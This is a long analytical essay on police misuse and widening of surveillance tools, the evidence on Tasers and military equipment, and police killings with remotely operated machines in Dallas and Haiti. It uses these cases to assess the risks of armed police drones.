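National rates of police killings are a poor predictor of how police would use armed machines. Much of the gap between countries seems to reflect how often officers meet people with guns and how much they fear them. Remote operators don't have that fear, but a force's habit of chasing people on foot may well carry over to drones. Sending a machine does not by itself prevent a death. Davis Vanguard reports that in 2025 American police sent drones or robots against at least 24 people whom they later killed, though nobody seems to have counted the similar standoffs that ended peacefully.

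The evidence about rules should carry over best to machines. New York had to persuade thousands of officers to follow its 1972 policy, whereas a manufacturer could program every drone in a city not to fire at a moving car. If the drones were autonomous, such settings would replace officers' discretion altogether. A bad setting would then affect every drone, and there would be no officers who might ignore a bad order.

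Findings about training would apply to remote operators and to the people who approve a machine's proposals, but not to an autonomous machine. The nearest equivalent for an autonomous machine is a software update, which engineers can test before installing it.

Machines should also be easier to audit. A drone can record every flight from launch to landing, including what the operator saw, what the software proposed, which settings were active and how long the operator took to approve the shot. São Paulo's results suggest that it matters whether the operator can switch the recording off. The log can also capture near misses, such as when the software marks a person as a threat and the operator recognises that they are harmless. Near misses are more common than deaths, so an inspector could notice a dangerous pattern years before it appeared in the count of people killed. If the log shows that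 an operator accepts every proposal within a second, the operator is probably not checking them.

But a log that only the police can read adds little to accountability, and Washington's null result gives reason to doubt that recording alone changes behaviour. British police forces have had to record their uses of force since 2017 (Home Office, *Police use of force statistics, England and Wales*, 2025), and the IOPC can investigate deaths independently of the police force involved. It began 103 such investigations in the latest year (IOPC, 2026). In the United States, the public record names an officer in only about 30% of the police killings in 2025, and Ohio now lets agencies charge for body camera footage. If police used an armed drone, its manufacturer might also hold the records and could refuse to release them on the grounds that they are trade secrets.

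Outsiders who get the records can find what insiders missed or hid. Campaign Zero describes a 2025 audit of Maryland's medical examiner, which found that the office had systematically misclassified homicides of Black people by police as accidental or undetermined deaths. The auditors could correct the record years later because the case files still existed and the state gave them access. A city that buys an armed drone could write preservation and outside access into the contract by having each flight's log go directly to an inspector whom the police do not employ, before anyone in the department can edit it.

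## Whether police keep new tools to their promised uses

An outside inspector who received every flight log could check whether police used an armed drone only for the emergencies they described when they asked for it. But a city has to decide whether to buy the drone before there are any flights to inspect. The closest evidence it has at that point is how police have used earlier tools, which they also usually promised to use narrowly.

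Police can break their promises about a new tool in two ways. Individual officers may misuse it, or the force may widen its authorised purpose until it covers uses nobody mentioned at the start. Audits are designed to catch misuse and may miss the widening entirely.

### Facial recognition in New Orleans

In 2022 the New Orleans city council allowed police to use facial recognition to look for specific suspects in violent crimes, but not to watch people in public. For each search, officers had to send a still image to a state office, where two trained examiners had to agree on a match. The department also had to report its searches to the council. These rules relaxed an earlier ban on the technology, which police had used for years anyway, according to Axios' *New Orleans delays decision on facial recognition expansion* (2025).

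From early 2023, officers also got matches from Project NOLA, a private non-profit run by former police officer Bryan Lagarde. More than 200 of its cameras scanned faces in the street and sent the name and location of anyone on a watchlist to an app on officers' phones. The Washington Post's *Police secretly monitored New Orleans with facial recognition cameras* (2025) linked the cameras to dozens of arrests, including at least four of people charged only with non-violent crimes. Police left all of these cases out of their reports to the council. In most of the arrests for which the newspaper obtained detailed records, officers did not mention facial recognition in their own reports either.

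Officers preferred the private network for understandable reasons. The official procedure had contributed to only one arrest since October 2022, and investigators complained that it was slow. Project NOLA claimed a role in at least 34 arrests.

The Post began requesting records about the alerts in February 2025, and a police captain identified the alerts as a possible problem during an internal review. The superintendent, Anne Kirkpatrick, had them turned off in April, a month before the newspaper published its investigation. She promised to find out how many officers had used the alerts and how often the matches had been wrong.

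Project NOLA's staff kept phoning, texting and emailing suspects' locations to the police. NPR's *Live cameras are tracking faces in New Orleans. Who should control them?* (December 2025) reported that Lagarde was still sending what he called "unsolicited" tips. But Stanley's ACLU article *New Orleans Police Continuing to Use Live Face Recognition Despite City Law* (2026) describes emails from November 2025 in which some officers asked for Lagarde's help, sending him photographs of people they wanted to find. A privacy researcher who had obtained the emails complained to the department, which dismissed the complaint, saying that sending a photograph was not a "use" of facial recognition.

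Stanley infers that the practice was continuing in April 2026, but the researcher had received no records from after November. Biometric Update's *Project NOLA reopens network to New Orleans Police, LFR alerts still suspended* reports that the automatic alerts to officers' phones did stay off. It also reports that Project NOLA had cut off the police's live access to its ordinary cameras in September 2025 because the department had given footage of a homicide to a television production company.

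The city's chief prosecutor, Jason Williams, defended the alerts by comparing Lagarde to a resident who sees a crime from her window and calls the police. The comparison would be fair if Lagarde had only volunteered information, but in 2024 a detective gave him pictures of a man who had snatched a phone. Lagarde found better ones, used facial recognition to identify the man and later put him on the watchlist. A few days after that, the cameras detected him and police arrested him.

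The New Orleans council never settled the matter. One member proposed an ordinance to expand police use of facial recognition, then withdrew it in August 2025. A year later, after the confusion over whether the drone manual allowed weapons, the council unanimously required quarterly public reports on police drones (*New Orleans Adds Oversight as Police Drone Program Expands*, 2026). These reports may help, but the 2022 ordinance also required reports, and police left out the cases that would have worried the council most.

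### Searching for number plates

Automated licence plate readers, or ALPRs, photograph passing cars and record where and when each one passed. Flock Safety, the best-known American supplier, has more than 120,000 cameras in over 6,000 communities, according to The Washington Post's *How rogue officers turned a nationwide camera network into a tool* (2026). An officer can enter a plate number and see where the car has been without getting a warrant. Police departments agree in their contracts to run searches only as part of genuine criminal investigations.

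Flock's system logs every search, and the logs show three kinds of use that few residents expected. The first to attract national attention was immigration enforcement. 404 Media's *ICE Taps into Nationwide AI-Enabled Camera Network, Data Shows* reported that local police were running searches for Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), a federal agency that had no formal contract with Flock. Researchers had obtained the logs through a public records request.

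*Leaving the Door Wide Open* (2025), from the University of Washington's human rights centre (UWCHR), found that at least eight police agencies in Washington state had shared their cameras directly with the US Border Patrol during 2025. Flock says it has since paused the Border Patrol's access. But EFF reports that federal agents have also got data from local officers who ran searches for them or lent them logins. EFF's *Are Your Local Police Using Flock Safety ALPRs to Scan for Immigrants?* (June 2026) describes a list of wanted vehicles that targets immigrants on ICE's behalf. Cameras can check every passing car against such a list without an officer running a search.

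Whether these searches are misuse depends on local law and policy, since some places allow their police to help immigration agents. In those places, it is more accurate to say that police have widened the tool's purpose. This distinction may not reassure residents who accepted the cameras as a way to find stolen cars.

The second unexpected use is for searches connected with protests. EFF analysed more than 12 million searches that 3,900 agencies had logged between December 2024 and October 2025. Together, more than 50 agencies had run hundreds of protest-related searches. Police in Tulsa, Oklahoma, ran at least 38. Officers in Lubbock, Texas, searched 5,966 camera networks for one vehicle and gave the reason as "protest veh." Some protest-related searches had a clear justification, such as finding people who had threatened to harm demonstrators.

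Hundreds of searches out of 12 million is less than one in 10,000. But EFF could identify only the officers who had typed in something revealing. About 20% of the searches had a vague reason such as "investigation" or "query", and nobody can tell from the log what those were for. The ACLU argues that audit logs in general are a weak check when they depend on what officers choose to write. Lawyers suing the city of Norfolk, Virginia, discovered that one officer had repeatedly given the reason as "la la la la" without anyone noticing.

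### Officers who searched for people they knew

The third use is personal. By August 2026 the Post had found at least 50 officers whom authorities had charged with or accused of unauthorised searches. In 26 cases, investigators said the officers had spied on current or former partners, former partners' new partners, or women they wanted to meet. The table gives examples from the Post and the Institute for Justice, a civil-liberties law firm that keeps a public list. Some of the allegations have not gone to trial.

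| Place | What the officer allegedly did | How it came to light | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Braselton, Georgia | The police chief searched about 600 times for his former girlfriend and her daughter | He told her, and she went to court | State agents arrested him; he died before trial |
| Milwaukee, Wisconsin | Searched nearly 180 times for a partner and her ex | The victims found their plates on a public website | He resigned; most officers lost access |
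| Pinellas County, Florida | Searched 300 times for a woman he wanted to date | Reporters saw odd patterns in the logs | Arrest |
| Little Rock, Arkansas | Searched 28 times in ten days for his ex-girlfriend | An audit | Dismissal |
| Menasha, Wisconsin | Checked whether his girlfriend had gone to an abortion clinic | She complained to another police department | Charge of misconduct in office; he pleaded not guilty |

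In Braselton, the victim, Marci Bakely, had no obvious person to report her former boyfriend to because he ran the local police. A judge refused her a restraining order because she could not prove that the stalking was continuing, and the police held the records that might have proved it.

Punishments for misuse vary widely. A California deputy went to prison for six years, though a jury had convicted him of other offences as well. A Florida officer got five years' probation and a $618 fine, and a Texas lieutenant got a two-day suspension. An Idaho sheriff kept looking up his wife's car, often more than once a day, even after a prosecutor had complained about him to the state. He avoided charges, partly because misusing a plate reader is not a separate crime in Idaho. Only 13 states require police to audit their searches, according to researchers at New York University. In Milwaukee, prosecutors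 charged an internal-affairs detective who had been investigating a colleague's misuse of Flock, after finding that the detective had misused it too.

The Institute for Justice's *Police Have Reportedly Used License Plate Readers to Stalk Romantic Interests* lists dozens of reported cases. It says that they usually came to light because the victim complained, and that internal investigations were the first to discover only a few.

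In April 2026, Flock introduced a feature that checks logs of officers' searches for suspicious patterns, such as repeated searches for one car or searches made off duty. The police department in Albany, Georgia, dismissed five officers after the feature flagged their searches. By August, *Flock camera abuse allegations mount after company rolls out audit tool* (Croft, 2026) was reporting a wave of dismissals and arrests across Georgia as departments audited themselves. *2 former officers arrested, accused of misusing Flock cameras* (WSB-TV, 2026) reported that at least 40 Georgia officers had been arrested or were under investigation by mid-November.

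The national count has risen just as quickly. The Institute for Justice's list had more than 140 incidents when it launched on 12 August, according to its *Public Interest Law Firm Releases New Page Tracking License Plate Reader Abuse* (2026). By early December, *The IJ Database of ALPR Abuse* (2026) had 279. Not all of these are misuse, because the list also includes police stops of innocent drivers after a camera misread a plate. Many of the additions also describe searches from earlier years, so the increase reflects the discovery of incidents more than how officers were behaving in the autumn of 2026.

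Flock's defenders consider the number of misuse cases tiny. David Ulevitch, a partner at one of its investors, called misuse "truly a nonissue" and said officers had been caught through Flock's logs who would otherwise have escaped. Of the Post's 50 cases, 46 involved Flock, which has about 140,000 active users, so roughly one user in 3,000 had faced an accusation. That rate excludes undetected misuse. If only one offender in 20 had been caught, the true figure would be about one in 150. Only about a quarter of agencies had switched on the optional automatic audit feature.

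A few officers can also account for a large number of searches. Prosecutors in Lufkin, Texas, accuse one officer of searching more than 10,000 times for his ex-girlfriend and people she knew. That is more searches than three average agencies combined ran during the months EFF studied. The department has since disabled its cameras.

Police also misuse databases other than number-plate records. In 2016 the Associated Press counted more than 325 cases between 2013 and 2015 in which American police employees were fired, suspended or resigned for misusing confidential databases, and more than 250 that led to milder discipline. Some had looked up former partners, neighbours and journalists. When any officer can search for anyone in a few seconds and the person will probably never know, some officers will misuse that access, even in an otherwise well-run force.

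### London publishes its mistakes

The Metropolitan Police, London's main force, use live facial recognition much more openly than New Orleans did. Officers usually park a van with cameras in a busy street, compare passers-by with a watchlist and stop people who appear to match. The force publishes the locations and results. Its *Live Facial Recognition helping to make the capital safer* (2025) reports that the cameras led to 962 arrests between September 2024 and September 2025.

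The software scanned more than three million faces that year and wrongly flagged ten people. BBC's *No arrests from false facial recognition alerts* reported that no false alert led to an arrest and that police did not stop four of the ten. In New Orleans, nobody outside the network can say how many matches were wrong, because neither the police nor Project NOLA has published a full list of cases.

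Eight of the ten people whom the London software wrongly flagged were Black. Whether that indicates bias depends on how many of the people who walked past the cameras were Black. If a fifth were, chance alone would produce eight or more Black people among the ten less than once in 10,000 times. If half were, it would do so about once in 18 times, which is suspicious but not conclusive. A watchlist with many Black people on it could also raise the number. Publishing the figures does not settle whether the software is biased, but it lets outsiders raise the issue and demand the missing data.

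The programme has grown even though the force has been open about it. The force said it would be "scaling up" its deployments, and Biometric Update's *Metropolitan Police to expand live facial recognition use even amid legal challenge* reported that it was doing so despite a court case against it. From October 2025 to March 2026, the force tested fixed cameras in Croydon, south London, where officers made 173 arrests in 24 operations, according to Biometric Update's *Met Police tout arrests, crime drop from permanent LFR camera pilot*.

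The Metropolitan Police also reported, in *Met makes one arrest every 35 minutes during live facial recognition pilot*, that crime in the area was 10.5% lower than in the same months a year earlier. A before-and-after comparison in one place is weak evidence that the cameras caused the fall. The technology also doesn't always produce arrests. The British Transport Police, a separate force, scanned over 330,000 faces at London railway stations and got no correct alerts and one false one, according to Big Brother Watch's *1 false alert, 0 matches by facial recognition cameras at London stations* (2026).

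In the London Assembly's *New report by Zoë Garbett AM urges immediate pause* (2026), Garbett, a Green Party politician, criticised the expansion, saying that the police had no clear legal authority for live facial recognition and that it disproportionately affected Black and brown communities. She found that over half of the deployments took place in areas with a higher share of Black residents than the London average. Innocent residents of those areas have their faces scanned more often, though the police could reply that they go where wanted people are likely to be.

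Garbett also found a gap in the force's openness. According to the London Assembly, the force's website still said on 26 February 2026 that it did not use handheld facial recognition, which lets an officer scan a person on the spot, although the mayor had revealed plans for a trial. It is reassuring that London's police count and publish their errors, but less reassuring that they largely decide for themselves how far the technology should spread.

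### What happened when police got Tasers

Surveillance tools do not hurt people directly, so the record of Tasers is a closer guide to how police might use an armed drone. That record is also relevant to Smith's hope that Tasers would replace guns and Calo's fear that police would overuse them.

Chicago's police department had mostly restricted Tasers to sergeants, but in March 2010 it began issuing them to patrol officers. The economists Bocar Ba and Jeffrey Grogger studied the results in *The Introduction of Tasers and Police Use of Force* (2018). Taser use increased sharply, and at first officers mostly used Tasers in addition to other kinds of force. After the department retrained its officers, they more often used Tasers in place of other force. Fewer officers got hurt, but the number of injured civilians did not change, and Ba and Grogger found no evidence that officers fired their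 guns less. Shootings are rare enough that they could have missed a small reduction, but probably not a large one.

Early results in California were worse. In 2009 the cardiologist Byron Lee and colleagues published figures from 50 police agencies there. In the first full year after an agency adopted Tasers, sudden deaths in custody were about six times as common as before, and fatal shootings more than doubled. Both then fell back to their earlier levels. Lee and his colleagues suspected that officers used the weapon too freely at first, which might have made some confrontations worse. The agencies supplied the figures themselves and the number of deaths was small, but the pattern resembles Chicago's, with early overuse followed by some correction.

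Research on injuries is more favourable to Tasers. In 2009, the criminologist John MacDonald and colleagues examined more than 24,000 uses of force by 12 American agencies and found that suspects were much less likely to get hurt when officers used a Taser. The rate of injuries to suspects fell by about half in Orlando and about 30% in Austin after police there adopted the weapons. Part of the difference across the 12 agencies may be that officers choose a Taser when they have room to stand back, and a fist or baton when they do not. That choice less easily explains the declines in Orlando and Austin, which compare injury rates before and after Tasers were adopted.

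A later British trial tested whether merely carrying a Taser changes an encounter. Barak Ariel and colleagues (2019) randomly chose which shifts in the City of London Police, which covers the financial district, would include officers with Tasers. Police used force 48% more often on the Taser shifts, although they used the Tasers only nine times in the year. The researchers suggested that the sight of a weapon makes people more aggressive. Assaults on officers also doubled, but only from three to six, which could easily be chance.

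Police use of Tasers has also drifted from its original purpose. In 2021 the IOPC reviewed 101 of its own Taser cases and thought officers might have used the weapon to make somebody comply, rather than to counter a threat, in about a quarter of them. These cases were serious enough to need independent investigation, so they are not typical of the many thousands of times a year that British officers draw or fire a Taser.

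This research supports Smith's claim that Tasers can reduce injuries, at least for officers, but gives little support to his hope that they will replace guns. If police got a drone armed with a Taser, a council should expect them to use force more often at first and should not count on fewer shootings. Chicago's retraining suggests that a department can partly correct the early increase.

### Armoured vehicles and SWAT teams

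The Pentagon programme that supplied American police with surplus robots has also given them much other military equipment, including rifles and armoured vehicles. In 2017 two teams of economists reported that places with more of this equipment had less crime. The same year, Casey Delehanty and colleagues reported that police with more of it killed more people in the four states they studied.

Two 2021 articles in *Nature Human Behaviour* found serious faults in the data behind claims that giving police military equipment reduces crime. *Counterevidence of crime-reduction effects from federal grants of military equipment to local police*, by Anna Gunderson and colleagues, showed that earlier records assigned equipment to counties rather than to particular police agencies, and that different versions of the government's inventory were inconsistent. With better data, the reduction in crime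 disappeared. Kenneth Lowande's *Police demilitarization and violent crime* examined the Obama administration's 2015 recall of some equipment and found no detectable effect on violent crime or officers' safety.

Lowande's result covers only the equipment that the government took back. By 2016 it had recovered 126 tracked armoured vehicles, 138 grenade launchers and 1,623 bayonets, and few people would expect the loss of bayonets to raise crime. Delehanty and colleagues found that military equipment leads to more killings, but they relied on data from the same federal programme, so the faults in the records cast doubt on their finding too. It is still unclear whether the equipment makes police more violent.

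American police created SWAT teams, which are heavily armed units, for sieges, snipers and riots. In *Militarization fails to enhance police safety or reduce crime but may harm police reputation* (2018), the political scientist Jonathan Mummolo studied their use in Maryland, where a state law had temporarily required every agency to report each deployment. Over five years, about nine in ten deployments were to serve search warrants. Police sent the teams more often to neighbourhoods with more Black residents, even after Mummolo accounted for local crime. Across the country, agencies that acquired a SWAT team had no detectable gain in officers' safety or fall in violent crime.

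Mummolo also ran survey experiments in which people read a news story with a picture of police. Those who saw heavily armed officers thought crime was worse in the city in the story and were less willing to support police funding. Participants saw the picture only once, so the effects may not last.

The Maryland figures are the most worrying precedent for an armed drone. Police had justified the unit by rare emergencies, but it spent most of its time on planned searches. No one had to break a rule for this to happen, since serving a warrant can be dangerous and each deployment may have had a defensible reason. In the earlier formula, the number of deployments, *N*, can grow many times over while the share that counts as misuse, *m*, stays at zero.

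### From a number plate to a killing

Counts of discovered misuse are a poor way to compare police forces. Suppose that one force's officers make 100 improper searches and its auditors catch half of them, while another's make 300 and its auditors catch one in 20. The force with the better auditors will have 50 known cases and the other will have 15. *Database Shows Abuse of License Plate Readers; Police Defend Their Use* (Jarrett, 2026) reports that Georgia accounted for 57 of the 170 incidents on the Institute for Justice's list in late August. Georgia's officers may misuse the readers more than others do, but the state also treats misuse as a crime, its investigators pursue these cases, and journalists in Atlanta have been looking for them.

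A city can better estimate how often police misuse searches by having an outside auditor check a random sample. If the auditor reviewed the case files behind 500 searches and found nothing improper, the true share of misuse would probably be below 0.6%, by the same statistical rule that applies to testing machines. The city would also learn something useful if the force could not produce the files. In Joplin, Missouri, campaigners who obtained the logs said officers had linked fewer than 3% of searches to a criminal case.

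Even a good estimate of the share of number plate searches that are improper could not be used directly as the share of drone flights that end in murder. Looking up a plate takes seconds, and the victim doesn't find out. Many officers who would look up an ex-wife's plate would never shoot her, because a killing leaves a body and usually a grieving family, and it can mean life in prison.

The formula can separate the two, because *k* is the chance that a misuse kills someone. Suppose that officers in force B, which flies its drone 400 times a year, used 1% of the flights to spy on people they knew, and that one such flight in 1,000 ended in a death. Misuse would kill one person every 250 years on average. The harm to the people they spied on would mostly be fear. According to an investigator's report, a Florida officer who had tracked his girlfriend's car grabbed her, reminded her that he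 had a gun and, when she threatened to call the police, told her they were already there. An officer could make the same kind of threat by flying an armed drone outside someone's window, without firing it.

How a department treats inconvenient rules is probably a better guide to how it would use an armed drone than how often its individual officers misbehave. New Orleans police worked around a procedure they found too slow, left the results out of their reports and then decided that sending photographs for matching did not count as using facial recognition. A department that reads its rules this way might also decide that a drone which rams people is not armed. The Post reported that officers in Austin and San Francisco had got around local bans by asking neighbouring forces to run facial recognition searches for them. These are a few departments among thousands, but a council deciding about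 an armed drone mainly needs to know about its own department.

How a department responds when misuse is discovered is also informative. In Indianapolis, where five officers are accused of misusing Flock license plate readers, the police chief said publicly that their conduct was criminal and "shook the foundation of trust" (Parks, 2026, *Five Indianapolis police officers accused of abusing Flock license plate readers*). Milwaukee took access away from most of its officers. Either response gives more reason for confidence than a clean record in a department that has never checked for misuse.

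For an autonomous machine, personal misuse by an officer matters less than who controls the list of targets. The researcher who obtained the New Orleans emails said that Project NOLA had no formal process for adding people to its watchlist, and that its staff had added some people for appearing with suspected gang members on social media. Such lists can also contain errors. In September 2026, police in Lexington, Kentucky, went to a couple's home at night with guns drawn because a camera system had misidentified their truck as one involved in a road-rage incident. The officers could at least talk to the couple before deciding whether to shoot. If police connected an autonomous weapon to a list like these, the people who maintained the list would in effect choose whom it could kill, and no officer at the scene could decide not to shoot.

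## What police have done with remotely operated lethal machines

Police have already killed people with remotely operated machines, and those killings are more direct evidence about armed drones than the record of plate readers or Tasers. There are very few cases, and the two with the fullest public record are a bombing in Dallas in 2016 and a drone campaign in Haiti that began in 2025.

| | Dallas, July 2016 | Haiti, from March 2025 |
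|---|---|---|
| Who authorised it | The police chief, for one emergency | The prime minister, for a continuing campaign |
| The threat | A gunman who had shot 12 officers and promised to kill more | Gangs that held most of the capital |
| Alternatives | Police negotiated first | Ground raids, often alongside the drones |
| Who died | The gunman | At least 1,243 people by January 2026 |
| Who investigated | A grand jury | Nobody, as far as the United Nations knew in August 2026 |

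### Dallas and Maine

On 7 July 2016 Micah Xavier Johnson, an army veteran, shot 12 police officers in Dallas, killing five. He then barricaded himself in a college building and told negotiators he had planted bombs and would kill more officers. Police fixed an explosive to the arm of a bomb-disposal robot, drove the robot up to him and detonated the explosive. The police chief, David Brown, approved the plan and said that other options would have put officers in grave danger. He later said his officers had come up with the idea in about 20 minutes.

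In *Op-ed*, a comment for the Future of Life Institute, Scherer (2016) argued that remote control made no legal difference. He thought the bombing met the usual American standard, which allows lethal force when officers reasonably believe it is necessary to prevent death or serious injury. He also wanted police departments to apply the same policy whether officers use force in person or from a distance.

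The same policy would allow less force from a distance, because a remote operator cannot claim self-defence. But officers sent in to arrest Johnson would have been in danger, so the case for the bomb depends on whether anyone had to go in. Whether the bomb was justified under the international standard, which requires a threat that is seconds away, is a close question. Johnson could have shot anyone who came within range, and police could not rule out the bombs he had described, although they found none afterwards. But police had surrounded him, and he had spent part of the night talking.

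In January 2018 a Dallas County grand jury declined to indict the officers. A grand jury decides whether there is enough evidence of a crime to hold a trial, which is a narrower question than whether police could have waited longer.

Scherer thought it might be years before police did anything similar, but less than two years later, in June 2018, police in Maine used a robot to set off explosives at the home of a mentally ill man during a standoff. Williams and Haring place this in Bangor, but it appears to have happened in Dixmont, a town to the south-west. The man survived and later sued. Police may have wanted only to break open the house, but an explosion that brings down a wall can kill anyone behind it.

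Two uses in two years are too few to call the practice routine, and American police do not seem to have killed anyone with a robot since. But the emergency in Maine was much less extreme than the one in Dallas, and Ryan Calo had warned of a shift in that direction.

### The task force in Haiti

Each pilot in Haiti wears a closed headset and sees the view from the explosive drone until it blows up, according to Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang* (2026). The drone cannot return once it has struck, so every attack is an attempt to destroy something or kill somebody.

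Haiti's prime minister, Alix Didier Fils-Aimé, announced a task force against the gangs on 1 March 2025, and the first drones struck a gang leader's base the same day, according to *Kamikaze Drone Operations* (2025), an investigation by the Haitian human rights group RNDDH. The Associated Press reported that the task force combines police units with private contractors and has worked outside the oversight of the National Police. According to JURIST, other countries had received no information about its mandate or members.

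The contractors work for Vectus Global, a company run by Erik Prince. He founded Blackwater, whose guards killed 17 Iraqi civilians in Baghdad in 2007. Coto (2025) reported in August that Vectus would send nearly 200 people to Haiti under a one-year deal. The Star's *Exclusive-Trump ally Erik Prince plans to keep personnel in Haiti* (2025) reported that Prince hoped to stay for ten years and help collect taxes.

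It is unclear who would be held responsible for a wrongful death. The prime minister created the task force, while foreign contractors and Haitian police carry out its operations. A White House official told Reuters, in a report carried by The Star, that the United States neither paid for the contract nor supervised it. However, the American ambassador confirmed that the State Department had licensed Vectus to export its services. By July 2026, American security officials were planning closer ties with the company, according to *US officials see closer ties with Trump ally Prince’s security firm* (Morland, 2026).

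RNDDH accepts that police often cannot reach the gangs' strongholds on foot, considers drones proportionate to the gangs' automatic weapons, and thinks they can be effective when used properly. But it objects to leaving them with a team that politicians control. It wants them run by a unit that includes all the country's law enforcement agencies and follows police ethics and international law. This position is close to the institutional view, and the people who hold it live with the results.

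On 19 August 2025 an explosive drone went off at a base in Kenscoff, in the hills south of the capital, killing two members of a police SWAT team and injuring five in what Reuters (2026) describes as an accident. RNDDH writes that the authorities publicly admitted using the drones only after these deaths, and that two months later it knew of no investigation. Troops from El Salvador, who arrived in October 2026 with their own explosive drones, lost three soldiers in a similar accident, Il Post reports.

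Drones killed at least 1,243 people and injured 738 in 141 operations in Haiti between 1 March 2025 and 21 January 2026, according to Human Rights Watch (2026), which compiled its count from attacks reported by organisations working there (quoted in Small Wars Journal's *Third Generation Gangs Strategic Note No. 61*). IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months* reports that attacks rose from 29 between August and October to 57 between November and late January. One strike killed 57 people.

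The average is about nine deaths per operation. Il Post treats this as roughly eight deaths per drone and contrasts it with Ukraine, where a similar drone usually kills one person. But some operations used several drones. RNDDH lists one with five and another with four, both over the Grand-Ravine neighbourhood in May 2025. *Inside Erik Prince's secretive operation taking on Haiti's gangs* (Paton Walsh and Hu, 2026) reports that the task force had carried out more than 2,000 strikes by October 2026. If each strike used a single drone, deaths per drone are probably far below eight.

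### The birthday party in Simon Pelé

The strike that has drawn the most criticism took place on 20 September 2025 in Simon Pelé, a poor neighbourhood of narrow alleys in Port-au-Prince. RNDDH, which interviewed survivors, relatives and neighbours, reported that the local gang leader, Steevenson Albert, was holding a birthday party and had invited children to come for presents and cash. At about 7:25 p.m. a drone exploded over the square where they were waiting. A second then hit the place where adults were dancing.

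Published death tolls differ. RNDDH counted at least 16 dead, eight of them children. Small Wars Journal cites Médecins Sans Frontières, the medical charity, for 13 dead, including three children. It also quotes an organised crime research group that puts the toll at 15, including eight children, and dates the strike three days later. The UN human rights office mentions four children who were playing in a street. Reuters reports that more than half of the 17 children Human Rights Watch counted as killed over the whole campaign died in this strike, which implies at least nine children.

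RNDDH's figure of 16 is the best supported, because RNDDH names 14 of the dead and describes where most of them were. The medical charity may have missed people who never reached one of its hospitals, and the UN office was giving an example rather than a full toll. Even 16 may be too low. RNDDH does not link any of the eight adults it names to the gang. They include a man selling drinks beside his 70-year-old father, a woman with a fried-food stall and a street vendor walking home. RNDDH also says that many adults died where people were dancing, so its count may leave out gang members who died there.

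Nothing suggests that the drones malfunctioned. People chose to attack a party to which a gang leader had invited children, either without knowing about the children or despite knowing. RNDDH blames poor intelligence and says the authorities squandered the money meant for gathering it. More accurate steering would not have helped, and might have killed more of the children in the square.

Albert survived the strike. He had many of the bodies taken to a morgue, and some parents accepted his help with the funerals. According to RNDDH, the prime minister's office said nothing about the strike in the following month, so some of the bereaved families got more help from the target than from the state. On 5 October police sent three more drones against Albert's men in the Delmas 19 district, and the gang left the area the next day.

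### What the United Nations has counted

BINUH, the UN office in Haiti, publishes figures every three months. Its overall totals include gang members, but the last column of this table combines deaths and injuries only among people whom the office does not associate with gangs.

| Quarter | People killed in all the violence | Share of deaths and injuries that occurred in security operations | Residents killed or injured by drones |
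|---|---|---|---|
| July–September 2025 | 1,247 | 61% | 39 |
| October–December 2025 | 1,523 | 62% | 32, including helicopter fire |
| January–March 2026 | 1,642 | 69% | 69 |
| April–June 2026 | 1,408 | Over 40% | 9 |
| July–September 2026 | 1,167 | Over half | 14 |

The 2025 figures come from BINUH's *Quarterly Report on the Human Rights Situation in Haiti* (2026) and the BINUH report on the following quarter. The 2026 figures come from BINUH's *Haiti* (2026), Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026), and a statement quoted in Small Wars Journal. In its own analysis, the journal mistakenly attributes the 69 victims in early 2026 to one strike on a gang leader's house.

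Harm to residents fell sharply after March 2026. The pilots may have become more careful or flown less over crowded streets. Il Post reports that attacks have slowed recently because gangs have left the central districts that the drones hit most often. It is impossible to tell which explanation matters more without the number of strikes in each quarter.

The UN human rights office found that 16% of those killed or injured in all security operations between March 2025 and January 2026 had no part in the violence. In Human Rights Watch's drone figures for almost the same period, the share is about 5.5%. Supporters of the drones could cite these figures as a sign that police on the ground do worse. A pilot in no danger may well choose targets more carefully than an officer under fire, as Arkin hoped robots would. But the drone figure may be too low, because independent observers have trouble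 reaching strike sites in gang territory and may record an unidentified young man as a gang member.

The police force that has the drones is also accused of deliberately killing people, or trying to, outside the law during ground operations. Between July and September 2026, the UN documented 44 executions and attempted executions by police officers, up from 14 in the previous quarter, Global Issues reports.

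Executions like these can be reported to the police inspectorate, which received 222 alleged cases in 2025, according to BINUH, although a referral does not guarantee a serious investigation. For the drones, Global Issues' *Haiti ramps up the fight against gangs in the capital* (2026) reported in August that the UN had no information about any investigation into casualties of security operations, including those involving the private company. In Dallas, by contrast, a grand jury considered the police killing of one man, who had murdered five officers.

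### Why 60 deaths out of 1,243 is not an error rate

Human Rights Watch's count of 1,243 deaths includes at least 43 adults who reportedly did not belong to criminal groups, and 17 children. Together they make up 4.8% of the dead, but it would be wrong to conclude that the drones hit the right person 95% of the time.

The 60 deaths are a minimum because they include only victims who somebody reported were not gang members. Victims nobody vouched for were probably counted as gang members. If a fifth of the supposed gang members were residents, residents would make up 24% of the dead. The UN human rights office also counted 60 deaths, of 47 adults and 13 children, but its figure does not confirm the first because it includes helicopter fire and stops six days earlier.

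The larger problem is that the figure counts the death of a gang member as a correct result. Under the international standard, police may not kill people merely for belonging to a gang when there is no imminent threat to life, so killing a gang member asleep in bed is as wrongful as killing his neighbour.

Let *g* be the share of the 1,183 supposed gang members who were about to kill or badly hurt someone when the drone struck. If every other death was wrongful, the wrongful share is

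[60 + (1 − g) × 1,183] / 1,243

| Share of supposed gang members who posed an imminent threat (*g*) | Wrongful share of all deaths |
|---|---|
| 100% | 5% |
| 50% | 52% |
| 10% | 90% |

Nobody has measured *g*, but Human Rights Watch saw no evidence that the strikes hit anyone who posed an immediate threat, which suggests that *g* is low. Some of the targets also make a high value implausible. RNDDH lists strikes on gang leaders' bases and on a makeshift toll post, and one strike hit a birthday party, where no attack was in progress. The toll post is harder to classify because gangs in that area have shot at passing vehicles.

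Prince has been open about wanting to kill gang members. He told Paton Walsh and Hu that "wars are won by taking significant numbers of enemy manpower off the battlefield", and said of gang members that "the best place for them is in the ground". A strike that kills 20 of them and no one else is a complete success by his standard, but could be 20 unlawful killings by the standard for police. The error rate therefore depends more on how the institution defines a target than on anything about the machine, since the drone, the pilot's skill and the deaths are the same under either standard.

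Children make the definition harder still. UNICEF estimates that between 30% and 50% of Haiti's gang members are minors, and a police commander told Paton Walsh and Hu that gangs under attack leave their youngest behind with orders to fight to the end. In August 2026, at least 32 boys aged 14 to 16, whom a gang had forcibly recruited, died in fighting with security forces in the district of Gressier. Global Issues does not attribute their deaths to drones. But a tally that only separates gang members from residents would count these boys as gang members, although they were also the gang's victims.

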